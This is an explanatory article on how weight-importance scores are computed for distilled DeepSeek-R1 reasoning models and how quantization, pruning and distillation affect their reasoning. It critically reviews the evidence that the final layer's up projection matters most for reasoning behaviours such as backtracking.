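# Weight importance and importance shift in compressed reasoning models

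## How weights are scored and what compression does to them

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 326 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, more than the largest single graphics processor could hold at the time. Developers therefore compress models by storing each weight in fewer bits (quantization), setting some weights to zero (pruning), or training a smaller model on a larger one's output (distillation).

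Compression usually makes a model somewhat less capable, and damage to some parts reduces capability more than damage to others. Researchers try to measure this difference with weight importance, a score for how much a chosen behaviour, or the model's prediction error, depends on a given part. A part's relative importance is its score divided by the sum of the scores for all parts. Its importance shift is the change in relative importance between two versions of a model, such as before and after quantization. Engineers can use these numbers to decide which parts to leave uncompressed. Researchers also use them to argue about where in the network an ability such as multi-step reasoning is located, which is a much more demanding use of the scores.

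### One transformer layer

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a model behind a behaviour, describes each layer as two blocks attached to a residual stream. The stream holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text so far. Each block takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it.

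The first block is attention, which moves information between tokens. Write x for the stream as it enters the layer, with one row per token, and Q, K, V and O for the query, key, value and output projections. With d as the width of an attention head, the first half of the layer is

x′ = x + softmax( (xQ)(xK)ᵀ / √d ) (xV) O

The product of queries and keys gives every pair of tokens a relevance number, and the softmax turns each token's row of numbers into proportions that add up to one. Each token receives information from the others in these proportions, and the value and output projections determine what that information is. A real layer runs several such heads in parallel and adds up their outputs, and a mask prevents each token from using information from later tokens.

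The second block is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. In the gated form that many recent models use, with G, U and D for the gate, up and down projections, it is

x″ = x′ + [ SiLU(x′G) ⊙ (x′U) ] D

The gate and up projections each expand the token's vector into a wider vector. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative numbers to nearly zero. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two wide vectors entry by entry, so the gate controls how much of each up-projection entry passes through. The down projection returns the result to the width of the stream. Both formulas omit the rescaling step before each block.

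These seven matrices are the modules. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so it has 224 modules. Every block only adds to the stream, so the final state is a sum of contributions, and it makes sense to ask how much came from one module. But the contributions are not independent. Each later block takes the running total as its input, so a module's effect on the answer includes whatever the rest of the network does with its output.

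### What a reasoning model is

A reasoning model writes out its working at length, in a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Much of the research on compressing such models uses the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek made public. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company first used reinforcement learning to train a version called R1-Zero. The model generated 16 attempts at each question, and training made the better-than-average attempts more likely. Attempts earned rewards for a correct final answer and for following the required format, but not for individual steps. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became much more common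 in them. DeepSeek produced R1 through further rounds of training for readability and general usefulness.

On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. R1's traces contain recognisable reasoning behaviours, such as backtracking from a failed attempt or testing an example. The length of the traces probably matters for compression too, since a small error at any of thousands of tokens could send the reasoning off course.

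### Quantization, pruning and distillation

The simplest form of quantization is round-to-nearest. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write it, for a group of weights w stored in b bits, as

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(b−1)

The step Δ is the gap between neighbouring values that the format can represent. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. At 4 bits the step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.07 rounds to 0.1. At 3 bits the step is 0.2, and the same weight rounds to zero. Each bit removed doubles both the step and the maximum rounding error. One unusually large weight also increases the step for its whole group.

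GPTQ, a method by Frantar and colleagues, tries to preserve a module's outputs when quantizing its weights. It first runs a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model and records the inputs X that reach the module with weights W. It then looks for quantized weights Ŵ that keep the squared error ‖WX − ŴX‖² small. It rounds the matrix one column at a time, adjusting the remaining columns after each step to cancel part of the error. It quantized models with 175 billion weights to 3 or 4 bits per weight in about four hours on one processor.

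AWQ is based on the finding that a few weights matter far more than the rest. Lin and colleagues rounded the weights of OPT-6.7B, an older Meta model, to 3 bits, and its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better) rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of weight channels that receive the largest inputs in 16 bits reduced perplexity to 11.39. Keeping the 1% with the largest weights only reduced it to 22.37, hardly better than the 24.23 from choosing channels at random. Mixed formats are awkward for hardware, so AWQ multiplies the important channels by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor, which shrinks the rounding error on those channels. Perplexity was 11.92 with a factor of 2 but 12.36 with a factor of 4, because too large a factor widens the rounding step for the other weights.

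Pruning has the same history on a smaller scale. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. On the 175-billion-weight OPT model, Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, found that it preserved accuracy only up to 10% sparsity, the share of weights removed, and that the model collapsed completely beyond 30%. Wanda, a method that Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed, scores the weight from input j to output i as

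S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of input j across the calibration text. Take an output with two inputs. The first has a weight of 0.1 and a typical input of 10, and the second a weight of 0.5 and a typical input of 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the first weight, which contributes 1.0 to the output. Wanda deletes the second, which contributes 0.5. Wanda ranks weights only against others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share.

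SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for deletions, much as GPTQ does after rounding. It estimates how much error each deletion would cause after this adjustment, and deletes the weights that would cause the least. It reached 60% sparsity on the same OPT model with a minor loss of accuracy. Sun and colleagues compared all three methods at 50% sparsity on seven ordinary language tasks. LLaMA-7B averaged 60.0% before pruning, 46.9% after magnitude pruning, 54.2% after Wanda and 54.9% after SparseGPT. Wanda lowered the 65-billion-weight version's average by 0.3 points.

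Distillation produces a different model. DeepSeek's engineers took open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights as students and trained them, without reinforcement learning, to reproduce 800,000 samples that the teacher, R1, had generated. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the Llama student with 8 billion weights scored 50.4% on AIME 2024, and the one with 70 billion scored 70.0%. A distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that the company trained directly with reinforcement learning. Studies of distillation usually compare a student's modules with those of the model it started from, because the teacher has a different design and its modules don't correspond to the student's.

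### How much reasoning is lost

In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) applied all three kinds of compression to R1 and the models distilled from it. They used AIME 2024 to test mathematics, FOLIO to test logical deduction and Temporal Sequences to test working out when a person was free. The fourth test, MuSiQue, contains questions that require combining several facts, and the models had to answer from memory. The table gives averages over three runs. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

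| Distilled model | Version | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal | MuSiQue (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 16-bit | 65.6 | 79.8 | 99.9 | 21.6 |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 66.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 | 18.2 |
| | 3-bit GPTQ | 46.7 | 71.8 | 99.3 | 11.9 |
| | 50% SparseGPT | 23.3 | 71.6 | 97.6 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-32B | 16-bit | 64.4 | 82.3 | 99.9 | 11.0 |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 68.9 | 80.6 | 99.6 | 11.8 |
| | 3-bit GPTQ | 44.4 | 74.2 | 98.9 | 11.6 |
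| | 50% SparseGPT | 25.6 | 75.1 | 97.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama-8B | 16-bit | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 4.4 |
| | 4-bit AWQ | 47.8 | 68.0 | 84.0 | 5.1 |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 42.2 | 66.2 | 65.9 | 4.7 |
| | 3-bit GPTQ | 11.1 | 65.0 | 67.3 | 2.9 |

Models quantized to 4 bits mostly score close to the originals. The small gains at 4 bits are best treated as noise, since one AIME problem is worth 3.3 points in a single run. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), a broader study of quantization alone, also recommends 4-bit weights as lossless. But 4-bit quantization is riskier for the smallest models. GPTQ lowered the 8-billion-weight Llama's score on Temporal Sequences by almost 16 points, although AWQ did not lower it at all. At 3 bits scores clearly drop, and the same Llama kept only about a quarter of its AIME score.

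How much accuracy a model loses to compression depends on more than the number of bits. The full R1 scored 76.7 on AIME in a version averaging 2.51 bits and 73.3 uncompressed, with one run of each. The compressed version, from the software company Unsloth, keeps the embedding matrix, the output layer and some small but sensitive components at higher precision. R1 is also nearly ten times the size of the largest student, so it may tolerate more compression before its accuracy drops.

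For pruning, Zhang and colleagues gradually raised the sparsity, with one run at each level. R1-Distill-Llama-70B scored 63.3 on AIME both unpruned and at 30% sparsity, then 56.7 at 40%, 26.7 at 50% and zero at 60%. The drop from 63.3 to 26.7 means it solved 8 problems instead of 19. Over the same range, its score on Temporal Sequences fell only from 100 to 97.2, and it didn't collapse until sparsity rose from 60% to 70%.

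Losses therefore appear sooner on harder tasks. For example, a pruned model in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long–Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026) lost 1.9 points on grade-school word problems, 3.1 on the harder MATH-500 set and 14.0 on AIME. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation. *OBC-Prune* (2026) reports that the same pruning methods hurt reasoning models far more than conventional models at equal sparsity, and attributes this to calibration text that never activates the circuits built by reinforcement learning. Weights in those circuits would get low importance scores when scored on such text.

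A quantized model can lose accuracy on problems where it still finds the correct answer. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that in up to 52% of the failures it examined, the model had produced the correct answer partway through its trace and then abandoned it. Accuracy alone does not distinguish these failures from ones where the model has lost the ability to do the mathematics.

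Pruning Llama-70B harmed its knowledge before its reasoning. Between 30% and 40% sparsity, its F1 on MuSiQue fell from 21.4 to 13.8, while it solved two fewer problems on AIME. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of weights affects a model's knowledge more than its reasoning, and they advise against pruning and distillation for tasks that depend on stored facts. A retrieval experiment supports their conclusion. When they supplied ten relevant passages with each question, the 7-billion-weight Qwen student's F1 rose from 3.6 to 13.5, higher than the 32-billion-weight student's score without passages, so the smaller model could evidently combine facts once it was given them.

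The evidence for the order of collapse is weaker than the conclusion suggests, because it comes from one model and 100 questions. Qwen-32B's F1 on MuSiQue was low to begin with and stayed near 10 up to 50% sparsity, by which point its AIME score had more than halved. Quantizing Llama-70B to 3 bits with GPTQ, which removes no weights, lowered its MuSiQue score slightly more than deleting half its weights did. The number of weights clearly matters for knowledge, but heavy rounding can also erase knowledge.

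### Three families of importance score

The most direct way to score a part of a model is ablation, which means removing the part, or replacing its output with zero or an average, and measuring what changes. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) defines the importance of a single weight as the squared change in the loss (the error that training minimises) when that weight becomes zero. Ablation measures a real effect, but it requires a separate evaluation of the model for every part, which is practical for 224 modules but not for eight billion weights.

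Wanda's score measures how much deleting a single weight changes the output of its own module, so it is similar to ablation but takes less compute. Deleting the weight changes that output by the weight times its input, and the size of the change over the calibration text is exactly |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖. The score does not account for whether later layers use the output.

Gradient estimates, the second family, predict the effect on the final loss without removing anything. Let a be a weight or an activation (a number that the network computes on the way to its output), and let L(a) be the loss as a function of it. A Taylor expansion gives the loss after a change δ:

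L(a + δ) = L(a) + L′(a) δ + ½ L″(a) δ² + …

Removing a means setting δ = −a. If everything after the first-order term is dropped, the predicted change in the loss is

L(0) − L(a) ≈ −a · L′(a)

Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient L′(a) for every part of the network in a single backward pass. Replacing an activation with a value other than zero changes only δ, and this version is called attribution patching. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) used it to score every connection in a small model with only two forward passes and one backward pass. To score a reasoning behaviour, researchers can take δ from the difference between a module's average activation on passages showing that behaviour and its average on all text.

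The first-order estimate is good for small changes to a weight but can be far off for removal, which is a large change. Suppose L = a² and a = 2. The gradient is 2a = 4, so the predicted change in loss on removal is −2 × 4 = −8. The true change is 0 − 4 = −4. The estimate is too large because it assumes that the slope at a = 2 continues all the way to zero, while the curve flattens out. Adding the second-order term, ½ × 2 × (−2)² = +4, gives the right answer. When a moves only from 2 to 1.9, the predicted change is −0.40 and the true change is −0.39. Syed and colleagues also found a twofold overestimate in one of their own tests.

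The gradient score can also underestimate the effect of removal. Let L = (a − 2)², again with a = 2. The loss is at its minimum, so the gradient and the predicted effect of removal are both zero, but setting a to zero raises the loss by 4. Training pushes a model towards points like this one, so a low gradient score is weak evidence that a part is dispensable.

The accuracy of these estimates depends on the setting. In image classifiers, Molchanov and colleagues found a rank correlation above 93% between their gradient scores and the measured effect of removing a unit. They also found that summing the products of weight and gradient over a large group before squaring lets positive and negative terms cancel, so the result hardly tracks true importance. Squaring each product before summing avoids this. Both methods treat parts as independent, so two modules that can substitute for each other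 may each look unimportant even though removing both would do serious damage.

The third family scores a module by the size of the difference between its weights before and after reasoning training. This directly measures what training altered and needs no text or gradients. But to first order, the effect of a weight change on the loss is the change multiplied by the gradient, so a small change in a direction where the loss is steep can matter far more than a large change in a direction where it is flat. The score also doesn't capture abilities that the model already had and that training only made it use more often.

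### Stored here, passes through here, or fragile here

Researchers can interpret a module's high score for a behaviour such as backtracking in three ways. The strongest claim is that the module's weights store what the model needs to produce the behaviour. A weaker claim is that the module carries information that the behaviour depends on but that other parts of the model produced. The third is that the model is fragile there, so damaging the module disrupts many behaviours, including this one.

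Research on factual recall has distinguished fairly well between the parts of a model that store a fact and the parts that pass it along. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues on sentences about the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. They added noise to the tower's name until the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored the original activations one position at a time to see which brought the answer back. The activations that mattered most were those of MLP blocks in the early layers, at the tokens of the name, and those of attention blocks in later layers, at the last token of the sentence. The researchers concluded that the MLPs retrieve the fact and that attention then transports it. Both places score highly, so a reader would not be able to tell from the scores alone which one held the fact.

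Fragility is harder to rule out. Sun and colleagues point to earlier work showing that large language models have a few activation features about 100 times the usual size, and that setting these to zero badly damages ordinary text prediction. A module that produces such a feature is likely to score as highly for an unrelated skill, such as spelling, as it does for backtracking. Rounding adds another kind of fragility, because one very large weight makes a module's rounding step coarse, and the module then loses its small weights regardless of its function.

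A module's importance score can also disagree with how much compressing it harms the model. Zhang and colleagues rounded only the first layer's up projection in R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 3 bits. Their gradient score had ranked this module last among the 32 up projections, yet the model's AIME score fell from 42.2 to 6.7. They attributed the drop to chance. Follow-up runs give this explanation some support, because the model scored 43.3 with the same module at 4 bits but only 30.0 at 5 bits, a milder treatment. With 30 problems per run, a single score cannot settle whether the drop was due to chance.

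The three claims lead to different predictions. If the model is merely fragile at a module, damage there should hurt unrelated tasks about as much as reasoning. If the module stores the behaviour, copying its weights into a matching model that lacks the behaviour should transfer at least part of it. If the module only passes information on, copying its weights should not transfer the behaviour, because the receiving model lacks the information it would pass on.

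## Scoring modules by reasoning behaviour in distilled DeepSeek-R1 models

Zhang and colleagues scored every module in three distilled models for four reasoning behaviours, in the same study that measured how much compression reduces accuracy. They concluded that the up projection in the final layer is one of the most important modules for reasoning, and tested this by damaging that matrix alone. The result was unexpected because earlier research on the same family of models had pointed to the middle layers.

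### Four behaviours and the middle layers

The four behaviours come from *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025). Venhoff and colleagues read 100 of R1's reasoning traces alongside 100 answers from GPT-4o and listed six kinds of passage. They then compared five distilled R1 models with five conventional ones on 100 tasks. The distilled models wrote about twice as many sentences per answer (27.6 against 14.4). They used a larger share of them for backtracking, example testing and uncertainty estimation (stating how sure the model is), and a smaller share for adding knowledge (recalling a relevant fact). Restating the task and making deductions were about equally common in both groups, so Venhoff and colleagues dropped those two.

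Venhoff and colleagues scored whole layers. For each layer, they averaged the residual stream over passages showing a behaviour and subtracted its average over all text. Researchers can add this difference, called a steering vector, to the stream while the model writes to make the behaviour more frequent, or subtract it to make it rarer. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each layer's vector would change the model's next-token predictions. The estimates peaked in the middle of the network. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, they selected layer 12 of 32 for all four behaviours. For the Qwen students, they selected layers 15 to 18 of 28 in the 1.5-billion-weight model and layers 24 to 29 of 48 in the 14-billion-weight model.

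The Llama student's first few layers also scored highly, but Venhoff and colleagues excluded them because the vectors there closely matched the embeddings of particular tokens (the model's input vectors for single words). Such vectors probably capture words rather than behaviours. On 50 new tasks, adding the chosen middle-layer vectors increased backtracking, uncertainty estimation and example testing, and subtracting them had the opposite effect. This direct test supports the gradient estimate for the middle layers.

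*From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) also points to the middle layers, using a different measure. The attention heads that draw most on the reasoning trace while the model writes its final answer are mostly in layers 8 to 16 of the Llama student and layers 14 to 22 of the 7-billion-weight Qwen student.

### From tagged passages to a score

Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to single modules. They took 120 outputs, 30 from each of their four benchmarks, and used GPT-4o to mark the passages that showed one of the four behaviours. They computed each module's activation (its output vector) at every token.

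For one module and one behaviour, the first step is a difference of means:

u = (1/|D₊|) Σᵢ ā(sᵢ) − (1/|D₋|) Σⱼ ā(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is a passage tagged with the behaviour, together with the five tokens before it, and ā(sᵢ) is the module's activation averaged over the tokens in sᵢ. D₊ is the set of outputs that contain at least one such passage, and |D₊| is the number of such outputs. D₋ is the set of all outputs, including those in D₊, and sⱼ is the whole text of one of them, including the prompt. So u is the average activation during the behaviour minus the average activation overall.

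The second step rescales u to the length of the module's mean activation:

ũ = u · ‖ā_all‖ / ‖u‖

where ā_all is the mean activation over all tokens and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The third step is attribution patching:

I = (1/|D₊|) · | Σᵢ ũᵀ ∂L(sᵢ)/∂a |

L(sᵢ) is the cross-entropy loss on the tagged passage, which measures how badly the model predicts the passage's tokens. The gradient ∂L(sᵢ)/∂a is the rate at which that loss changes with each number in the module's activation a. Each term in the sum is the dot product of the rescaled vector ũ with this gradient, which estimates how much the loss on one passage would change if the activation moved by ũ. The importance I is the absolute value of the sum, divided by the number of outputs. Each module gets one score for each behaviour.

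Suppose a module outputs two numbers, which average (3, 4) over all text and (3.4, 4.3) on backtracking passages. The difference u is (0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5. The mean over all text has length 5, so rescaling u to that length multiplies it by ten and gives (4, 3). If the average gradient is (−0.02, 0.01), its dot product with the rescaled u is −0.08 + 0.03 = −0.05, and the score is the absolute value, 0.05.

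Rescaling removes the size of the difference, so the score does not depend on how much the module's activity changes when the model backtracks. If the module averaged (3.04, 4.03) on backtracking passages, close to its average on all text, u would be ten times shorter but point the same way, and the score would still be 0.05. The score does depend on how large the module's activations are in general and on how sensitive the loss is in one direction.

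The step ũ is also as long as the mean activation, and first-order estimates are least reliable for large steps. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) recommends using attribution patching only as a first screen, then flagging doubtful estimates and correcting them with a second-order term. Zhang and colleagues apply no such correction, although they test a few modules directly.

Low scores need particular caution because attribution patching can overlook parts that matter. *AtP* (2024) identifies two causes. When a few tokens already receive nearly all the attention, gradients are a poor guide, so query and key projections may score too low. Positive and negative effects can also cancel out. The formula above can cancel effects too, because it sums over passages before taking the absolute value. A module that would raise the loss on half the passages and lower it on the other half could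 score close to zero. Venhoff and colleagues avoided this by averaging absolute values.

### How reliable the tags are

The scores can only be as specific as GPT-4o's tags. To check the tags, Zhang and colleagues repeated the tagging at a temperature of 0.1 instead of the default 1, which makes GPT-4o's output less random. An evaluator then sampled ten outputs for each behaviour and calculated the share of tags that were correct.

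| Behaviour | Correct tags, temperature 1 | Correct tags, temperature 0.1 | Rank correlation of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | 90% | 94% | 0.89 |
| Uncertainty estimation | 78% | 75% | 0.80 |
| Example testing | 90% | 87% | 0.86 |
| Adding knowledge | 86% | 96% | 0.49 |

For adding knowledge, the 95% confidence interval on the correlation runs from −0.22 to 1.00, so ten outputs were too few to establish whether the ratings agree. The percentages are also somewhat generous, because an output with no tags counted as fully correct and the evaluator did not count passages that GPT-4o had missed. Zhang and colleagues accept the misses because the tagging still yields on the order of a thousand passages, which is enough to compute averages.

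*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's backtracking tags with a search for the word "wait" on traces from the same Llama student. If GPT-4o's tags are taken as correct, 63% of the search's hits were backtracking, and the search found 65% of all backtracking. When Ward and colleagues judged the sentences themselves, about 83% of the hits were backtracking. Some of the disagreement therefore came from GPT-4o, which sometimes labelled backtracking as something else, such as uncertainty estimation. Such errors would make the importance scores for backtracking and uncertainty estimation look more alike than they should.

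### The final layer's up projection

In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, several of the highest-scoring modules for all four behaviours are in the final layer. The highest-scoring module is that layer's up projection, which holds 0.7% of the model's weights. This differs from the results of Venhoff and colleagues, who identified middle layers, and from another group's claim that attention's output projection matters most for reasoning.

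The final layer's up projection also stands out in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but so does that layer's key projection. Zhang and colleagues then scored DistilGPT-OSS-qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights distilled from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models instead of R1. Its final-layer up projection ranked first or second for every behaviour, and only the same layer's gate projection ever ranked above it.

The evidence is therefore stronger for the final layer's MLP as a whole than for its up projection in particular. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues call the up projection "one of the most important components", which fits the evidence better than their occasional description of it as the most important module. All three models learned to reason from a teacher's outputs. Zhang and colleagues did not score a model that learned directly through reinforcement learning, so the pattern may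 be specific to distillation.

### Rounding one module at a time

If the scores identify the weights that reasoning depends on most, damaging the top-ranked module should reduce accuracy more than damaging others. Zhang and colleagues tested this by rounding five modules of R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 3 bits, one at a time, with plain round-to-nearest, leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

| Module rounded to 3 bits | Rank by score | AIME 2024 | FOLIO | Temporal | Average |
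|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.2 | 71.9 | 81.5 | 65.2 |
| Layer 32 up | first overall | 20.0 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 48.9 |
| Layer 32 gate | second in its layer | 33.3 | 62.1 | 67.2 | 54.2 |
| Layer 32 value | last in its layer | 43.3 | 68.0 | 79.6 | 63.6 |
| Layer 31 up | second among up projections | 33.3 | 70.0 | 64.4 | 55.9 |
| Layer 1 up | last among up projections | 6.7 | 64.5 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

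Rounding the top-ranked matrix lowered average accuracy by 16.3 points. Rounding the gate projection or either of the other two up projections, which are the same size, lowered it by between 9.3 and 14.7 points. Rounding the value projection in the same layer as the top-ranked matrix lowered it by only 1.6 points, but this comparison is less fair because the value projection has one fourteenth as many weights, so rounding it disturbed far less of the network.

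The 14.7 belongs to the first layer's up projection, the exception mentioned earlier, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to chance. In support of this they read the outputs, and found much more gibberish from the model with the damaged final-layer matrix. Its answers took up 10.9 megabytes, compared with 7.5 for the model with the damaged first-layer matrix. They then ran AIME again at other bit widths and on the Qwen student:

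| Model and precision of the rounded matrix | Final layer's up projection | First layer's up projection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, 3 bits (original test) | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama-8B, 4 bits | 20.0 | 43.3 |
| Llama-8B, 5 bits | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| Qwen-7B, 3 bits | 16.7 | 46.7 |

All three new comparisons support the ranking, but the evidence from the Llama student alone is still weak. Over the three bit widths, the model solved 20 of 90 problems with the final-layer matrix rounded and 24 of 90 with the first-layer matrix rounded. The Qwen result is much clearer. Rounding the first layer's up projection left the score at 46.7, the same as the unquantized model's average, while rounding the final layer's up projection lowered it by 30 points.

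### What thirty problems can settle

AIME scores vary considerably from run to run. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 runs each for nine models on three mathematics tests. Changing only the random seed produced standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, and the variation was especially large on the smallest tests, including AIME. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists scores from 41.7 to 61.7 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with different seeds.

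Every AIME score in the single-module tests equals a whole number of problems out of 30. Averages over three runs would usually fall between whole numbers, so the scores probably come from single runs. The gap between 20.0 and 6.7 is four problems, which chance could easily produce, and Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the exception is reasonable. But chance could also have affected comparisons that support them. For example, the final layer's up and gate projections differ by 5.3 points in average accuracy, and four AIME problems account for 4.4 points of that difference.

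The other two tests are larger, with 203 questions in FOLIO and 250 in Temporal Sequences. The intact model averages 76.7 on these two. Rounding one of the three high-ranking modules lowers the average to 63.4 (the final layer's up projection), 64.7 (the final layer's gate projection) or 67.2 (layer 31's up projection). Rounding either of the two low-ranking modules does less damage, leaving an average of 72.5 (the first layer's up projection) or 73.8 (the final layer's value projection). The check therefore works better without AIME. However, the gap between the final layer's up and gate projections shrinks to 1.3 points, which is too small to single out one matrix.

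The follow-up runs also show a gap that noise does not explain. Rounding only the final layer's up projection to 4 bits lowered the AIME score to 20.0. AWQ rounds that matrix and the other modules in every layer to 4 bits, yet its model scored 47.8, and the 4-bit GPTQ model scored 42.2 (both averaged over three runs). Four bits are evidently enough for this matrix when the method rounds carefully, so the damage in the single-module test must come at least partly from the crude rounding.

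The cause may be how many weights share a rounding step, a number Zhang and colleagues do not report for these tests. AWQ and GPTQ typically give every 128 weights their own step. If a whole matrix shared one step, a single large weight could make that step too coarse for the others. Suppose the largest weight is 1 and most of the others are around 0.02. The step is 0.25 at 3 bits, 0.125 at 4 bits and 0.0625 at 5 bits, so a weight of 0.02 rounds to zero at all three. Extra bits would then help very little, which roughly matches the results of 20.0, 20.0 and 26.7. If this explanation is right, the test partly detects matrices with outlying weights, whatever their function.

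The gibberish supports the same conclusion, because a model that writes it has lost more than its ability to backtrack or test an example. Zhang and colleagues did not try the damaged models on ordinary text prediction or on a task that needs no reasoning, so their check cannot distinguish a module that reasoning depends on from one that all fluent writing depends on. It does show that the final layer's MLP is easy to damage and that the damage matters, which is useful to anyone compressing the model.

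### Closeness to the output and large activations

What an earlier layer adds to the residual stream can influence every later block, but the final layer's contribution goes straight to the step that converts the stream into a probability for each possible next token. The scoring formula uses a loss on those probabilities. Many backtracking passages open with a word such as "wait", so a final-layer module can change the loss on such a passage just by making that word more or less likely, even if much earlier layers caused the model to backtrack.

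Ward and colleagues found signs of this in the same Llama student. They computed a backtracking vector from the residual stream at each of the 32 layers and measured how directly it raised the probability of words such as "wait" and "but". Vectors from late layers raised the probability of these words directly but produced less backtracking when added to the model. The most effective vectors came from around layer 10, close to Venhoff and colleagues' layer 12. A layer-10 vector computed from the base model's activations did not directly raise the probability of these words at all, but still produced backtracking in the student.

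These experiments concern the residual stream, not single modules, so they do not refute the module scores. The two sets of results are compatible if the middle layers determine that the model will backtrack and the final layer, including its up projection, turns this into words.

Another reason for doubt is that the results for the four behaviours are similar. In the Llama student, the same module scores highest for adding knowledge and for backtracking, even though adding knowledge is more common in conventional models than in distilled ones. Different behaviours could share a module, but a module that affects almost any text would also produce this result. Scoring passages unrelated to reasoning, such as plain narrative, would have been a simple way to check.

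Large activations could also raise the score, because the formula multiplies by the length of the mean activation, but only if later steps do not shrink them again. A weaker connection to the output means a smaller gradient. Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, ran 512 samples of web text through models with gated MLPs, including Llama models. In certain early and late layers, they found extreme values at the input to the down projection, which is the product of the gate and up projections' outputs. Quantizing the inputs of the four worst-affected modules in LLaMA-2-7B raised its perplexity from 7.37 to 11.77, while quantizing those of four modules from the middle of the ranking raised it only to 7.38. So some late MLP blocks are fragile on ordinary text, at least when engineers quantize activations. Zhang and colleagues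 quantized weights instead.

These spikes alone probably do not explain the high score. They occur on only a couple of tokens per text, such as the first token or a line break, so they add little to an average over thousands of tokens. Early layers also have spikes, yet the first layer's up projection scored lowest of all the up projections, though the early spikes may not occur in the first layer itself.

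Zhang and colleagues cross-check their ranking against the factors by which AWQ scales up channels. In the 4-bit version of the Llama student, the final layer's up projection has the second-largest factor of all the up projections, which they regard as strong agreement. But AWQ bases its factors on the size of the inputs a matrix receives, without using tagged passages or gradients. The agreement would therefore be expected if the matrix mattered for reasoning or if it simply received large inputs.

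### The base model's scores

The best evidence that position alone does not explain the Llama student's scores comes from Llama-3.1-8B, the base model from which DeepSeek trained that student. It has the same 224 modules in the same places, but its scores are very different. No module clearly stands out for backtracking, example testing or adding knowledge. For uncertainty estimation, the final layer's output projection scores highest, and the up projection is not among the top three modules even within that layer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation created the pattern in the student, and that the original weight values play little role in its reasoning.

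They support this with a map of the importance shift between the two models, which closely resembles the map of the student's own scores. The resemblance adds little to the argument, because it would also appear if the base model's importance were spread evenly. Each module would then have a share of 1/224, or about 0.4%, and subtracting the same number from every share leaves the pattern unchanged. The shift map also shows only modules whose share is higher in the student than in the base model, so it may omit the output projection that ranked first for uncertainty estimation.

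The difference between the two models shows that closeness to the output is not enough for a high score. Closeness may still contribute, because a final-layer module also scored highest in the one case where the base model had a clear leader. Distillation trained the student to write "wait" and "maybe" in places where the base model would not. If the student's final layer has become important for producing those words, the scores would change in this way regardless of where the reasoning takes place.

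The interpretation of the comparison also depends on which text the base model was scored on, which Zhang and colleagues do not specify. If they used the student's traces, the base model was processing text it would rarely write and predicts less well, which alters the gradients. If they used the base model's own outputs, the tagged passages were different and probably contained much less backtracking. Either choice could change the scores without any change in where the model reasons.

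Ward and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by running both models on the same traces, which the student had written. They computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations at layer 10, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (1 would mean identical directions). Adding the base model's vector to the student produced backtracking about as well as adding the student's own vector. Neither vector produced backtracking in the base model. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the representation and that distillation repurposed it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original weights play little role. However, the vector explains only part of the behaviour, since the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent and sometimes did not backtrack when it was present.

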